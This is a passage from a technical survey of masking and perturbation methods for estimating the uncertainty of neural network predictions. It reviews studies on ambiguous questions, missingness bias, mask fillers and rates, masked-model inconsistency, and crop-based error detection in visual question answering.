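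The MORSE results in the table average the scores from four runs. An ordinary masking test, which uses the plain variance of a network's predictions, had an error of about 1.2 with four masked copies. It overtook the learned score only after 16 to 128 masked runs, depending on the network and the training data.

The masking policy used in training also affects the score. Gao and colleagues trained models with 30%, 50% or 70% of each sequence hidden, then tested them all on the same inputs with the same masks. The average estimated variance rose from 0.0126 to 0.0154 to 0.0202. They recommend choosing a policy that hides the kind of evidence likely to be missing in use.

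The separation between context and model failed on another benchmark, which used curves with a single pulse at a random position. Computing the exact best predictions was impractical, so Gao and colleagues approximated them with networks trained on an unlimited supply of new curves. MORSE was designed to estimate contextual variation, but its score was closer to training-set variation (an error of 1.545) than to contextual variation (an error of 3.332). Ensembles of five models came closer than MORSE to both.

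Insufficient training may explain part of this failure. With 2,048 training curves, the average spread of MORSE's predictions was 0.022, compared with 0.034 for the reference. As the training set grew from 512 curves to 32,768, the error of this spread fell from 1.987 to 0.917, while the average variation between models trained on different data fell by about half. This matches the proposition's prediction, but it means a tester with limited data may not be able to tell the two kinds of variation apart.

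Dependence on context also doesn't always indicate a mistake. When Gao and colleagues used MORSE's score directly to find errors in the classification of heart recordings, its AUROC was 0.34, so right answers usually got higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. This may be because a recording that gives the model very little information can get both a low score and a wrong diagnosis, as the two causes of zero spread suggest.

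### Finding ambiguous questions

Altering the input can also help identify ambiguous questions. "When did the team win the championship?" has no single answer unless the team is specified. A language model may assume a particular team and answer consistently, in which case repeating the same question does not reveal the ambiguity.

*Why Don't You Know?* measures how common this problem is using 539 sets of related questions. Each set has one version with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The study compares 16 uncertainty methods, none of which alters the question, on five models. Its main measure is 0 when a method's uncertainty score is no better than random at choosing which answers to reject, and 1 when the score is perfect.

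Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single answer but 0.429 on questions with several acceptable answers, because correct answers varied and so looked uncertain. The score was 0.444 when the test mixed vague questions with single-answer ones, because the models usually interpreted a vague question in only one way, and their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

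In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to expose a question's other meanings by making small edits to it. They require that no edit change whether the question is ambiguous. They also rule out edits that involve interpreting the question, because a language model asked to paraphrase it may choose one meaning and remove the ambiguity.

One version of their detector uses the model's internal signals to find the most influential words, then masks, deletes or replaces them. In the reported experiments, it chose three words per question and tried up to four dictionary synonyms for each, so the results are better evidence for replacement than for masking. Another version works without access to the model's internals and applies fixed rules, such as changing "who" to "which person" or adding "according to the passage". Both versions pool the answers to the original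 and edited questions and estimate how many distinct meanings there are among them.

The two versions had average AUROCs between 0.613 and 0.641, depending on the model, across four sets of text and image questions. The best of four existing methods averaged 0.570 to 0.588. The gain is consistent, but with scores this low, both versions still make many mistakes. The best single result was 0.790, on questions about images. The gains were less consistent when each question came with a long Wikipedia passage, possibly because the passage steered the model to one meaning regardless of the edits.

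Paraphrasing did worse, as Chen and colleagues expected. On one set of image questions, replacing their edits with a language model's paraphrases lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. It also made the ambiguous questions look less uncertain than they did with no edits.

Masking can't specify which meaning is intended in this way, and it can make a clear question ambiguous. For example, hiding "Chicago Bulls" in "When did the Chicago Bulls first win the championship?" makes it unclear which team the question is about. Random masking therefore breaks the requirement that an edit leave a clear question clear, and a tester could mistake ambiguity created by the mask for ambiguity in the original question.

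The detector's mistakes also show that the spread mixes different kinds of uncertainty. In one test on image questions, the detector found 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the 164 it missed, 154 had an unclear reference, such as "it" when the picture contains several objects. For 69 of these, the model gave at most two answers across all the edits. Among the false alarms, 22 were counting questions, where the answers probably varied because the model was bad at counting.

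### Tracing uncertainty to parts of a prompt

A user can't tell from a single score which part of a question to clarify. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) addresses this by adding information to the question instead of hiding parts of it. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases and another proposes meanings for each. A third answers the question under every combination of meanings, and a fourth groups the answers.

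Lee and colleagues then compute mutual information as before, with clarified questions in place of masked copies. They call the result, which is the average entropy that clarification removes, aleatoric. The name fits reasonably well here because each clarification is something the user might have meant. But the score depends on the language model proposing realistic meanings, just as a masking score depends on the masking policy.

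Dividing the mutual information among phrases is difficult because clarifying one phrase can partly clarify another. In Lee and colleagues' example, "The man in the suit walked into the bank," learning that the man is a bank robber makes it unlikely that the bank is a riverbank.

They handle this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. Suppose that clarifying "the man in the suit" alone reduces entropy by 0.6, clarifying "the bank" alone reduces it by 0.5, and clarifying both reduces it by 0.8. "The man in the suit" contributes 0.6 if clarified first and 0.3 if second, so its share is the average, 0.45. "The bank" contributes 0.5 or 0.2, so its share is 0.35. The shares add up to the full 0.8. Counting only what each phrase adds after the other is clear would give 0.3 and 0.2, leaving 0.3 of the reduction unexplained.

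Hiding words one at a time has a similar flaw. If "artful" and "intelligent" are each enough to make a review positive, hiding either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Shapley values would give both words credit because they also account for what happens when both are hidden. However, they require a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially. For example, if five phrases in a question each have two possible meanings, the question has 32 versions.

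On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.658 using GPT-4, compared with 0.609 for the best alternative. The gain was much larger on AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another: the method scored 0.777 using GPT-5.4 mini, and no alternative exceeded 0.593. The AmbigQA result was less robust, because when GPT-5.4 mini supplied and grouped the answers, the method scored 0.636, slightly below the 0.646 of an older method that also uses clarifications but gives only one score per question.

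Lee and colleagues also tested whether the phrase scores help with rewriting questions. A language model playing the user used the scores to revise highly uncertain questions. The revisions changed 5.5 words on average and lowered entropy by 0.039, or about a tenth. Revisions based only on semantic entropy changed 6.5 words and lowered entropy by 0.033. Revisions based on the older clarification method increased entropy by 0.063, perhaps because its single score did not show which words to change.

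## How much should be hidden, in what units, and with what replacement?

A masking policy sets how many pieces of the input to hide, how large each piece is, and what replaces it. These choices determine how much information each masked copy loses and how much it differs from the inputs the model usually receives.

### When the mask itself changes the answer

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 photographs and compared the effect on two image classifiers. One was a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. It slides small filters across a picture and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they painted the missing squares black. The other was a vision transformer, so they could leave the missing patches out.

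As black squares covered more of each picture, the ResNet's answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a picture covered in black squares resembles. The drift occurred even when the squares covered the least important parts of each picture first, so lost evidence can't explain most of it. With a quarter of the picture covered, the ResNet's new answers were mostly unrelated to the photograph, while the transformer's were usually close in meaning to its original answer. A masking test on this ResNet would give a high flip rate for easy and difficult photographs alike.

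Masking can change a transformer's answer even when the evidence for that answer stays visible. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a fine-tuned vision transformer correctly found a tumour. When they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the model changed its answer to "healthy".

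Both papers measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after masking. Sridhar and colleagues make this comparison with the same divergence that Luo and colleagues use for free-text answers.

Suppose a review classifier labels 50% of intact reviews positive but only 20% of masked copies. The bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. If no negative answers flip, then 60% of the masked copies of reviews originally labeled positive must have flipped. Positive answers would look doubtful and negative ones reliable, so the flip rate would mostly reflect which label the model gave the intact review.

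A bias of zero doesn't rule out the problem, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Not every shift is a fault, either. If most reviews are negative, a good classifier should lean towards negative when the decisive words are hidden.

### What to put in the gap

For an encoder such as BERT, the mask token is the obvious replacement because it marks the gap and keeps the other words at their positions. But pretraining used few mask tokens and fine-tuning usually uses none, so an input with half its words masked is unlike anything BERT was trained on.

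Deleting words shifts every later word forward and leaves no sign of a gap. Words that were far apart can become adjacent, and the result may be a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "not worth the ticket" leaves "worth the ticket". A mask token in the same place at least gives the model evidence that a word is missing.

The hidden parts of an image can be filled in several ways, none of them neutral. Jain and colleagues repeated their ResNet experiment with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Blurring the hidden squares reduced the bias, but some photographs were still recognisable when entirely blurred, so blurring hides less than it appears to. They also tried eight fill colours in LIME, a tool that ranks the parts of a picture by how much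 masking them changes the model's output. For the ResNet, the top-ranked parts agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would.

A plausible substitute, such as a synonym or an image patch filled in by another model, makes the copy look normal but adds new information. In the film review from earlier, Marjanović and colleagues' automatic synonym replacement changed "an artful intelligent film" to "an disingenous sound film". "Artful" can mean cunning, so the substitution replaced praise with criticism.

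Averaging over several substitutes is safer. Suppose the hidden word in "The film was ___ good" is "very" with probability 0.8 and "not" with probability 0.2, and the classifier gives the completed sentences probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being positive. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, which is what a consistent classifier should give for the sentence with the gap. Averaging requires a second model to propose the words and an extra run for each one, and the result depends on how realistic the proposals are.

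The tester can also hide parts of the input by giving their positions zero weight in every self-attention layer. The other positions then receive no information from them but keep their own places in the sequence. Dropping image patches has the same effect, as long as the software adds position information before dropping them. Jain and colleagues found that vision transformers handled black patches much better than ResNets did, and that dropping the patches further reduced the bias caused by masking. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which vision transformers classified pictures correctly with patches dropped, while a ResNet chose plausible but wrong classes for masked versions of the same pictures.

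This approach requires access to the model's internals, and built-in support for missing inputs doesn't guarantee a neutral result. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts tables with missing values, became more biased on two medical datasets when Sridhar and colleagues left values missing instead of filling them in with averages.

### The 2024 comparison with everyday noise

Marjanović and colleagues compared masking with the kinds of damage that occur in ordinary text. They used five models that are small by current standards. The encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have 110 to 125 million parameters, and the decoders GPT-2 and OPT have about 350 million each. They fine-tuned every model to judge the sentiment of film reviews and of Twitter posts, and to identify posts that were hate speech.

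They then damaged the test texts in seven ways. Two replaced whole words with a special token, either the mask token or the unknown-word token. Three made small spelling changes by inserting a random character, replacing a character with a random one, or replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard. The other two rewrote words in "leetspeak", which turns "artful" into "@r7ful", or replaced them with synonyms. They damaged between 0 and 95% of the words, in nine steps. They chose the words at random, or began with those that human annotators had marked as important or those to which the model's gradients were most sensitive.

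Replacing words with special tokens usually reduced accuracy the most, and the mask token was typically the worst. Synonyms and keyboard typos reduced it the least. Corrupting the words marked by annotators reduced accuracy more than corrupting random words, except at very high levels of corruption. Choosing words by a gradient-based order reduced accuracy more than choosing them at random only when about 5% of the words were corrupted.

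They also measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities and by the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout. Both usually rose as damage increased, but more slowly than accuracy fell. RoBERTa's uncertainty rose only slightly on film reviews, though its accuracy fell as much as the other models' did. Mask tokens, unknown-word tokens and leetspeak made four of the five models less uncertain on hate speech as their accuracy fell. A high probability on a heavily masked copy is therefore weak evidence that the remaining words support the answer.

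The comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from strangeness, because masking also removed more information than changing one letter, which usually leaves a word readable. Some words had no synonym, so the synonym condition changed fewer words than its nominal level suggests. The film review test also had only 62 texts.

Mask tokens did particular damage to ELECTRA on Twitter posts, and this one result does suggest that their unfamiliarity was the problem. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped in, so the network that a tester later fine-tunes has never received a mask token.

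### Replacement in large language models

Choosing a replacement is harder for decoders, which usually have no mask token. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask words in prompts and note that the common practice is to replace them with a specific token or vector.

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias from masking in the decoder Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. On such questions, this bias means that the model favours certain answer options when words are masked, regardless of the question. They replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". They also tried deleting words, hiding them from attention, and retraining the model on questions with about half the words hidden. Across their text, image and table data, changing the filler gave inconsistent results.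 Retraining reduced the vision transformer's bias on brain scans to 0.0007, but Llama's bias was still 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on the other, almost as large as in the invented review example.

*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) suggests a less arbitrary filler. To make an unmodified language model predict several future tokens at once, its method appends improvised mask tokens to the prompt. Each one starts as the mean of the prompt's token embeddings, and the paper reports that matching the prompt in this way improves the predictions. A tester with access to the embeddings could replace a hidden word with the same mean, though a filler that works at the end of a prompt may not work in the middle.

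Masked diffusion language models have a real mask token and generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Their training covers a wide range of mask rates, so it includes heavily masked text. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which training draws a number between 0 and 1 and masks each token with a probability proportional to it. Training may include fewer examples of masked questions, because the prompt stays visible while the model generates its answer, as *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) explains. The model may also treat a mask in the question as another blank to fill.

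### Tokens, words, phrases and patches

Hiding random tokens is easy to program, but its effect depends on how each model splits words, so Qin and colleagues hide whole words instead. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. Masking one token could leave Llama with most of the word but would hide all of it from Qwen, so the two models' stability scores would not be comparable.

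Some meanings depend on more than one word. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "beginner", and hiding either one destroys that meaning. Qin and colleagues measure such joint effects by masking. If v is the log odds of the correct answer, the joint effect of two words is

> v(both visible) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither)

With values of 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the joint effect is 1.6, so nearly all the evidence comes from the pair. A tester who hides single words would count the phrase as two fragile pieces of evidence instead of one. Measuring every combination takes as much computation as it does for Shapley values (a 13-word question needs 8,192 masked copies), so in practice a tester would group words with a parser or a list of idioms.

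Instructions and formatting should normally stay visible. Qin and colleagues mask only the words of the question and its options, and leave the surrounding template alone. In one of their examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned a right answer into a wrong one, so masking such a word would test the model's sensitivity to layout.

Masking scattered patches of an image leaves part of almost every object visible, while masking one large block can remove an object completely. Jain and colleagues tried squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide and found the ResNet's bias at every size, although it was weaker for very large squares. Small black squares may cause more bias because they form a more regular pattern.

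The shape of the hidden region also affects how much of the image a transformer loses. Its patches are fixed at 16 pixels wide, so Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that a hidden region touched. A 28-pixel square can touch nine patches, which together cover almost three times its area. They also hid superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour. Hiding random superpixels changed the transformer's answers more than hiding the same number of random patches, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. A fair comparison of units should match the area hidden, not just the number of pieces.

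### How much to hide

At a low mask rate, many copies may be identical to the original. If each word has a 5% chance of being hidden, about 60% of the copies of a ten-word review will have no gaps. Marjanović and colleagues hid a fixed share of the words, so at their 5% level any text with fewer than 20 words stayed intact. A flip rate of zero for such a text would not be evidence that the answer can be trusted.

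A low rate also rarely removes all of the evidence when it is repeated. In the earlier example, "artful" and "intelligent" both disappear in 1% of copies at a rate of 10%, and in 25% at a rate of 50%. Raising the rate exposes answers that depend on a few words, but eventually leaves too little text for any reader to judge.

For images, the useful rates are higher. Liu, Matsoukas and colleagues (2022), in *PatchDropout*, fine-tuned vision transformers on a random share of each picture's patches. They then measured accuracy on complete pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

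| Share of patches visible in training | Accuracy on complete pictures |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 83.0% |
| 30% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 80.1% |
| 10% | 75.9% |

Even the model that received only about 20 of the 196 patches in training was right three-quarters of the time. When Liu and colleagues also removed patches at test time, accuracy hardly fell as long as at least half remained, and models trained with missing patches always did better than those trained on complete pictures. If hiding half a photograph has so little effect, masking at that rate will change few answers and so will separate few inputs.

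Models that generate text can fail more abruptly. In *From Uncertainty to Trust*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied models that turn a picture into visual tokens and then describe it. For every new word, they ran three copies with different visual tokens hidden and used the most common prediction. When they masked 30%, 50% and 70% of the tokens at random, about 20 to 25 of 500 descriptions broke down, with the model repeating a word such as "skiers", sometimes hundreds of times, until it reached the length limit.

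These breakdowns almost never happened when they hid mainly the tokens with high uncertainty scores. They hid the least uncertain tokens with a probability of 10%, and the most uncertain ones with a probability of 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the copy. This may have hidden fewer tokens overall, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of tokens reduced the breakdowns. Either way, a masking test would count a breakdown as a changed answer, even though endless repetition is not evidence of doubt about the picture.

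The right masking rate also depends on how the model represents its input. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens for a picture and InstructBLIP only 32, so each of InstructBLIP's tokens represents more of the picture. Fang and colleagues avoided their heaviest masking setting because it degraded InstructBLIP's output.

A tester who can't settle on one mask rate can use several, but should not draw a new rate at random for each copy. With only a few copies, one input might get mostly light masks and another mostly heavy ones. Giving every input the same number of copies at each rate, say 10%, 30% and 50%, is fairer, and the flip rate should be reported at each rate. Sridhar and colleagues found that bias varies with the mask rate, which is another reason to keep the results separate.

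### Why different masks can give contradictory answers

Training with masks prepares a model for gaps in its input, but it doesn't make the model's answers under different masks agree. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why with a counting argument. If a text has two words, each either "yes" or "no", there are four possible texts. Their probabilities add up to one, so three numbers describe the whole distribution.

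A left-to-right model uses exactly three: the probability that the first word is "yes", and the probability that the second is "yes" after each possible first word. A masked model that predicts either word from the other uses four, two for each position. Nothing forces those four numbers to fit a distribution that has room for only three. For a text of L words and a vocabulary of V, the counts are

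> numbers needed: V^L − 1
>
> numbers from single masks: L × (V^L − V^(L−1))

With a realistic vocabulary, the second count is close to L times the first, and masks over several words add many more.

*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example of the resulting contradiction. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 probability that the second word is "yes", and a 0.9 probability that the first is "yes" when the second is. The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.81. But if the model also gives a 0.1 probability that the first word is "yes", and a 0.1 probability that the second is "yes" when the first is, the probability of the same text is 0.01.

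Young and colleagues found that real models give probabilities that contradict each other. For RoBERTa, they calculated one probability from seven related ones and compared it with the model's own value. Across 7,431 sets of word pairs, the two typically differed by a factor of more than two.

Their experiment with UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on masked text, is more relevant to masking tests. They asked it multiple-choice questions using different mask patterns, some hiding the last few tokens of the question and others hiding stretches in the middle. In every case they gave the hidden tokens back to the part of the model that writes the answer, as if it had already generated them. No information was missing, yet on subjects where the model's ordinary accuracy was above 40%, its answers differed between two patterns 14% of the time on average.

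A masking test on such a model could therefore give a flip rate well above zero even when it hides nothing. But disagreement leveled off as the number of patterns increased to ten, so the answers to some questions never changed. Choosing the most confident answer across the patterns often improved accuracy considerably.

Classifiers have a similar weakness. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only complete texts, so it doesn't train a classifier to give "The film was ___ good" the 0.77 that the complete sentences imply.

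### Training the model on masked inputs

A tester can reduce these problems by fine-tuning the model on masked inputs with their correct labels. With enough data, this training moves the model's predictions towards the probability of each label given only the visible parts, which is the answer it should give.

When Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half the patches missing, the ResNet changed its answers much less often under masking. The vision transformer behaved much as before, because dropping patches had already affected it little. Masked training doesn't have to reduce accuracy on complete inputs. Liu and colleagues varied the hidden share between 0 and 50% during training, and accuracy on complete ImageNet pictures rose from 83.17% to 83.32%. But masked training doesn't always remove the bias, as the Llama results show.

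The main drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model. Jain and colleagues point out that findings from a retrained model may not hold for the original. This is a serious problem when the aim is to judge answers from an existing system, but not when the retrained model is the one that will be used. In that case, the tester should recheck its accuracy and calibration. A tester also can't retrain a model that a company offers only through an online service.

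Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation and leaves the model unchanged. It replaces the raw class scores z from a masked copy of the input with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. With four answer options, this means fitting only 20 numbers. They recommend a separate correction for each mask rate. The method needs the raw scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

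The correction also has a drawback for masking tests, because it is fitted to make the scores match the model's answer on the intact input, whether or not that answer is right. It may therefore remove some flips that reflect a real loss of evidence, along with those caused by the mask. Fitting it only on inputs that remain clear after masking would reduce this risk.

### A procedure for choosing a policy

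The following procedure uses a control group of easy inputs to check how much instability the mask itself causes.

1. Decide what kind of evidence might be missing or misleading in actual use, and choose a unit that matches it. For reviews this might be words or phrases, and for photographs, blocks large enough to cover an object.
2. Start with the replacement closest to the model's training: the mask token for an encoder that learned with it, or dropped patches for a vision transformer. For a decoder, try at least two replacements, since none is clearly neutral.
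3. Collect perhaps 100 easy inputs for each class. The model should answer them correctly, and the evidence should be so plentiful that a person can still answer from the masked copies. Reviews that repeat their verdict in every sentence are suitable. Have someone read a sample of the copies to make sure.
4. Run these inputs at several mask rates and record the flip rate for each class. If 15% of the copies of easy reviews flip and 20% of the copies of ordinary reviews do, the mask may be causing most of the instability.
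5. For text, insert the same number of mask tokens between the words without removing any. Changes in the answer then come from the tokens and the shifted positions, because every word is still there.
6. Discard any policy that often flips the easy inputs or pushes them towards one class. Among the rest, choose the one whose scores best separate right from wrong answers on labelled data, and keep it fixed.

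Steps 4 and 5 should also track the model's probabilities, or its raw scores if they are available, because a distortion that leaves the answer to an easy input unchanged can change the answer to a borderline input. If masking lowers the top score by about the same amount on every easy input, the masking policy is distorting the results even if none of the answers change.

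## How well does the score find wrong answers?

Few studies directly measure whether hiding part of an input exposes wrong answers. The most detailed results are for models that answer questions about pictures, in tests that hide whatever the question does not ask about.

### Cropping to the relevant region

To choose the region to keep, Luo and colleagues have a language model list the key objects in the question and in the tested model's answer, and a detector called GroundingDINO draws a box around each. They then crop the picture to the smallest rectangle that contains all the boxes. This keeps the space between the objects, so the tested model can still answer a question such as "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" If the detector finds nothing, which happened for at most about 1.5% of questions, they keep the centre of the picture.

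The model answers 16 times from the whole picture and 16 times from the crop. The divergence described earlier measures how much the two sets of answers differ once grouped by meaning. A large divergence suggests that the background was influencing the model.

If the crop keeps all the relevant evidence, as this interpretation assumes, it changes each possible answer's raw score only by removing the background's contribution. Luo and colleagues prove that when these changes are small,

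> divergence ≈ ½ × variance of the changes across answers

Suppose "red" and "blue" are equally likely given the crop, and the background raises the score of "blue" by 1 relative to "red". The variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. If the background raised both scores equally, the divergence would be zero.

The method assumes that cropping doesn't change the relevant region's contribution. In a check of this assumption, the median estimated change was between 0.38 and 0.75, much smaller than the typical gap of 3.6 to 4.8 between the top two raw scores. But the background's contribution, which the method is meant to measure, changed by only 0.50 to 1.00. For one model on one set of questions, both changes were 0.75. The estimate for the relevant region may be too high because it came from comparing the crop with a picture whose surroundings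 were painted black, which could have affected the scores. Even so, these numbers don't show that the divergence isolates the background's influence.

Luo and colleagues tested two open-weight models, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 2,000 questions from each of three collections. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, OKVQA has questions that require outside knowledge, and AdVQA has questions meant to make models fail. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong answers. Semantic entropy used 32 answers to the whole picture, the same number of answers that the masking method generated. The last column is for perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities of the words in a single answer.

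| Questions | Model | Cropping method | Semantic entropy | Single-answer perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | InternVL | 0.813 | 0.787 | 0.703 |
| VQAv2 | Qwen | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| OKVQA | InternVL | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.654 |
| OKVQA | Qwen | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| AdVQA | InternVL | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.657 |
| AdVQA | Qwen | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.664 |

The cropping method has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in every row, by 0.009 to 0.026. With 2,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01. The difference between two methods tested on the same questions usually has a smaller standard error, but the smallest gains could still be due to chance.

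### What the crop contributes

The scores in the first column are for a weighted sum of 5% divergence and 95% semantic entropy, with the entropy computed from the 16 answers to the whole picture. The divergence has more influence than its weight suggests, because it can be much larger than the entropy. In the earlier example of the car whose colour changed from red to blue, the entropy was 0.23 and the divergence was 2.37. The weighted sum would be 0.34, compared with 0.22 if the answers had not shifted.

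Luo and colleagues also tried the mixture with other alterations. On VQAv2 with InternVL, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.787. The mixture reached 0.813 with the targeted crop, 0.802 with a random crop and 0.803 with noise added to the whole picture, so a random crop gave more than half of the improvement. On AdVQA with Qwen, however, the random crop scored 0.719, which was worse than semantic entropy alone, while the targeted crop scored 0.745.

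The choice of region matters much more when the divergence is used alone than when it is combined with semantic entropy. Used alone, the targeted crop beat the random one by 0.065 on VQAv2 and 0.092 on AdVQA with InternVL, and by 0.116 and 0.140 with Qwen. This is good evidence that hiding irrelevant content produces a more informative shift than hiding content at random.

Another experiment used GQA, a collection in which the relevant objects already have boxes. InternVL's AUROC was 0.721 with these boxes and fell steadily to 0.610 as random crops replaced them. These scores appear to be for the divergence alone, since the mixed score on GQA was about 0.80. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 to 0.79 on GQA, so the divergence was probably the weaker error detector, even with accurate boxes. It is useful as a supplement because it can catch some consistent mistakes that semantic entropy misses.

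The result also depends on the detector. Replacing GroundingDINO with Florence-2 raised InternVL's AUROC by 0.009 on both VQAv2 and AdVQA, but lowered Qwen's by 0.012 on VQAv2 and 0.010 on AdVQA. These changes are about as large as some of the method's gains over semantic entropy.

Using the model's answer to choose the crop creates a further risk. If the model's answer is based on the wrong object and names it, the crop may keep that object in view. The model would then give the same answer before and after cropping, so the wrong answer would look stable.

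The cropping method did worst with Qwen on POPE, a test that asks whether a particular object is in a picture. Its AUROC was 0.645 to 0.662 on the three versions of the test, while perplexity from a single answer scored 0.652 to 0.685. It did better with InternVL, scoring 0.748 to 0.759, while semantic entropy scored at most 0.723.

Luo and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its very concentrated predictions, which make grouping less reliable. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 before cropping and 0.95 afterwards. There is more than a one in three chance that all 32 answers will be "yes". If they are, the divergence is zero and the score does not reflect the change.

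They also developed a faster score that avoids grouping. For each word of an answer generated from the crop, the score uses the probabilities the model would give every possible next word with the whole picture. It averages those words' vectors, weighted by probability, and measures how far the generated word's vector points away from the average. Mixed with semantic entropy in the same way, this score reached 0.786 to 0.832 on POPE with Qwen. On the three question collections, it was usually within 0.01 of the divergence and took about half the time. The masked copies may therefore contain useful information even when one score performs poorly.

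### Sliding a block of noise across a picture

A simpler test for image classifiers hides one small block at a time. *Uncertainty Quantification Based on Block Masking of Test Images* (2025, later published in the journal *Information*) fills a 20-pixel square with random colours and moves it across the picture in steps of 10 pixels, producing a masked copy at each position. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. The confidence score combines that label's average probability with a term that falls as the probability varies more between copies.

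The study compares this score with Monte Carlo dropout and with the classifier's ordinary probability. It measures calibration, so it can't tell us how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. These are the expected calibration errors on undistorted pictures, where lower is better:

| Pictures | Block masking | Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | 0.069 | about 0.01 | about 0.05 |
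| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.026 | about 0.015 | about 0.040 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.007 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

Block masking was never the best of the three, and it had a higher error than the ordinary probability on three of the four collections. The approximate values come from graphs in an earlier paper that used separately trained networks, so small differences in the first two rows mean little.

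The method did better on pictures with moderate blur, noise, fog and similar distortions. On these, it had the lowest median calibration error of the three on iNaturalist, and its calibration was also better on Places365. Averaging its score with the dropout score improved calibration further on distorted Places365 pictures, but raised the error on undistorted ones to 0.079.

The mask rate may explain the weak results on clean pictures. A 20-pixel block covers less than 1% of a 224-pixel picture, so most copies keep nearly all the evidence. For CIFAR-10, the study offers another explanation, that training on randomly cropped pictures had made the network insensitive to small missing areas. All the classifiers were convolutional networks. Masks disrupt these more easily than they disrupt vision transformers, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

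### Disturbing something other than the input

A tester can also leave the input intact and disturb the model's internal processing. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* switches off a random 15% of the attention heads in one layer, about 60% of the way through the network. The model writes its answer normally, then evaluates that answer 40 times with different heads switched off. The score measures how much the model's predictions disagree across these runs. One version counts disagreement less when the competing words are similar, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

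The paper's ratings measure how much each method helps to reject wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-4B, this version scored 0.52 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, while semantic entropy scored 0.46. On BabiQA, which tests simple reasoning about short stories, the scores were 0.66 and 0.54. But on TriviaQA, where the model answered without a passage, head masking scored 0.66 and the ordinary probability of the answer scored 0.72.

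The paper predicted this failure, because attention heads carry information from the passage to the answer, while much of a model's stored knowledge lies elsewhere in the network. The researchers also removed the passages from SQuAD, another reading test. Head masking had been about as good as the ordinary probability with the passages, but it was significantly worse without them. Input masking probably has a similar limit. If a question asks only for a remembered fact, hiding words mostly makes the question unclear and is a weak test of whether the model knows the answer.

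Some models are also too robust to masking for the test to work. Masking heads in Llama-2-7B hardly changed its answers on BabiQA, whether they were right or wrong. The score was 0.27, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary probability.

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a little random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. They do this to every token in the question and the response, repeat it 20 times, and measure how much the probability of each response token varies. A second version instead moves the embeddings in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response.

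The score can be used to look for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on 300 mathematics responses that contained an error, the 10% of sentences with the highest scores included that step in 45% of responses when the score was computed with the directed changes, and in 40% with random noise. Choosing the sentences that contained the least probable tokens found it in only 19%.

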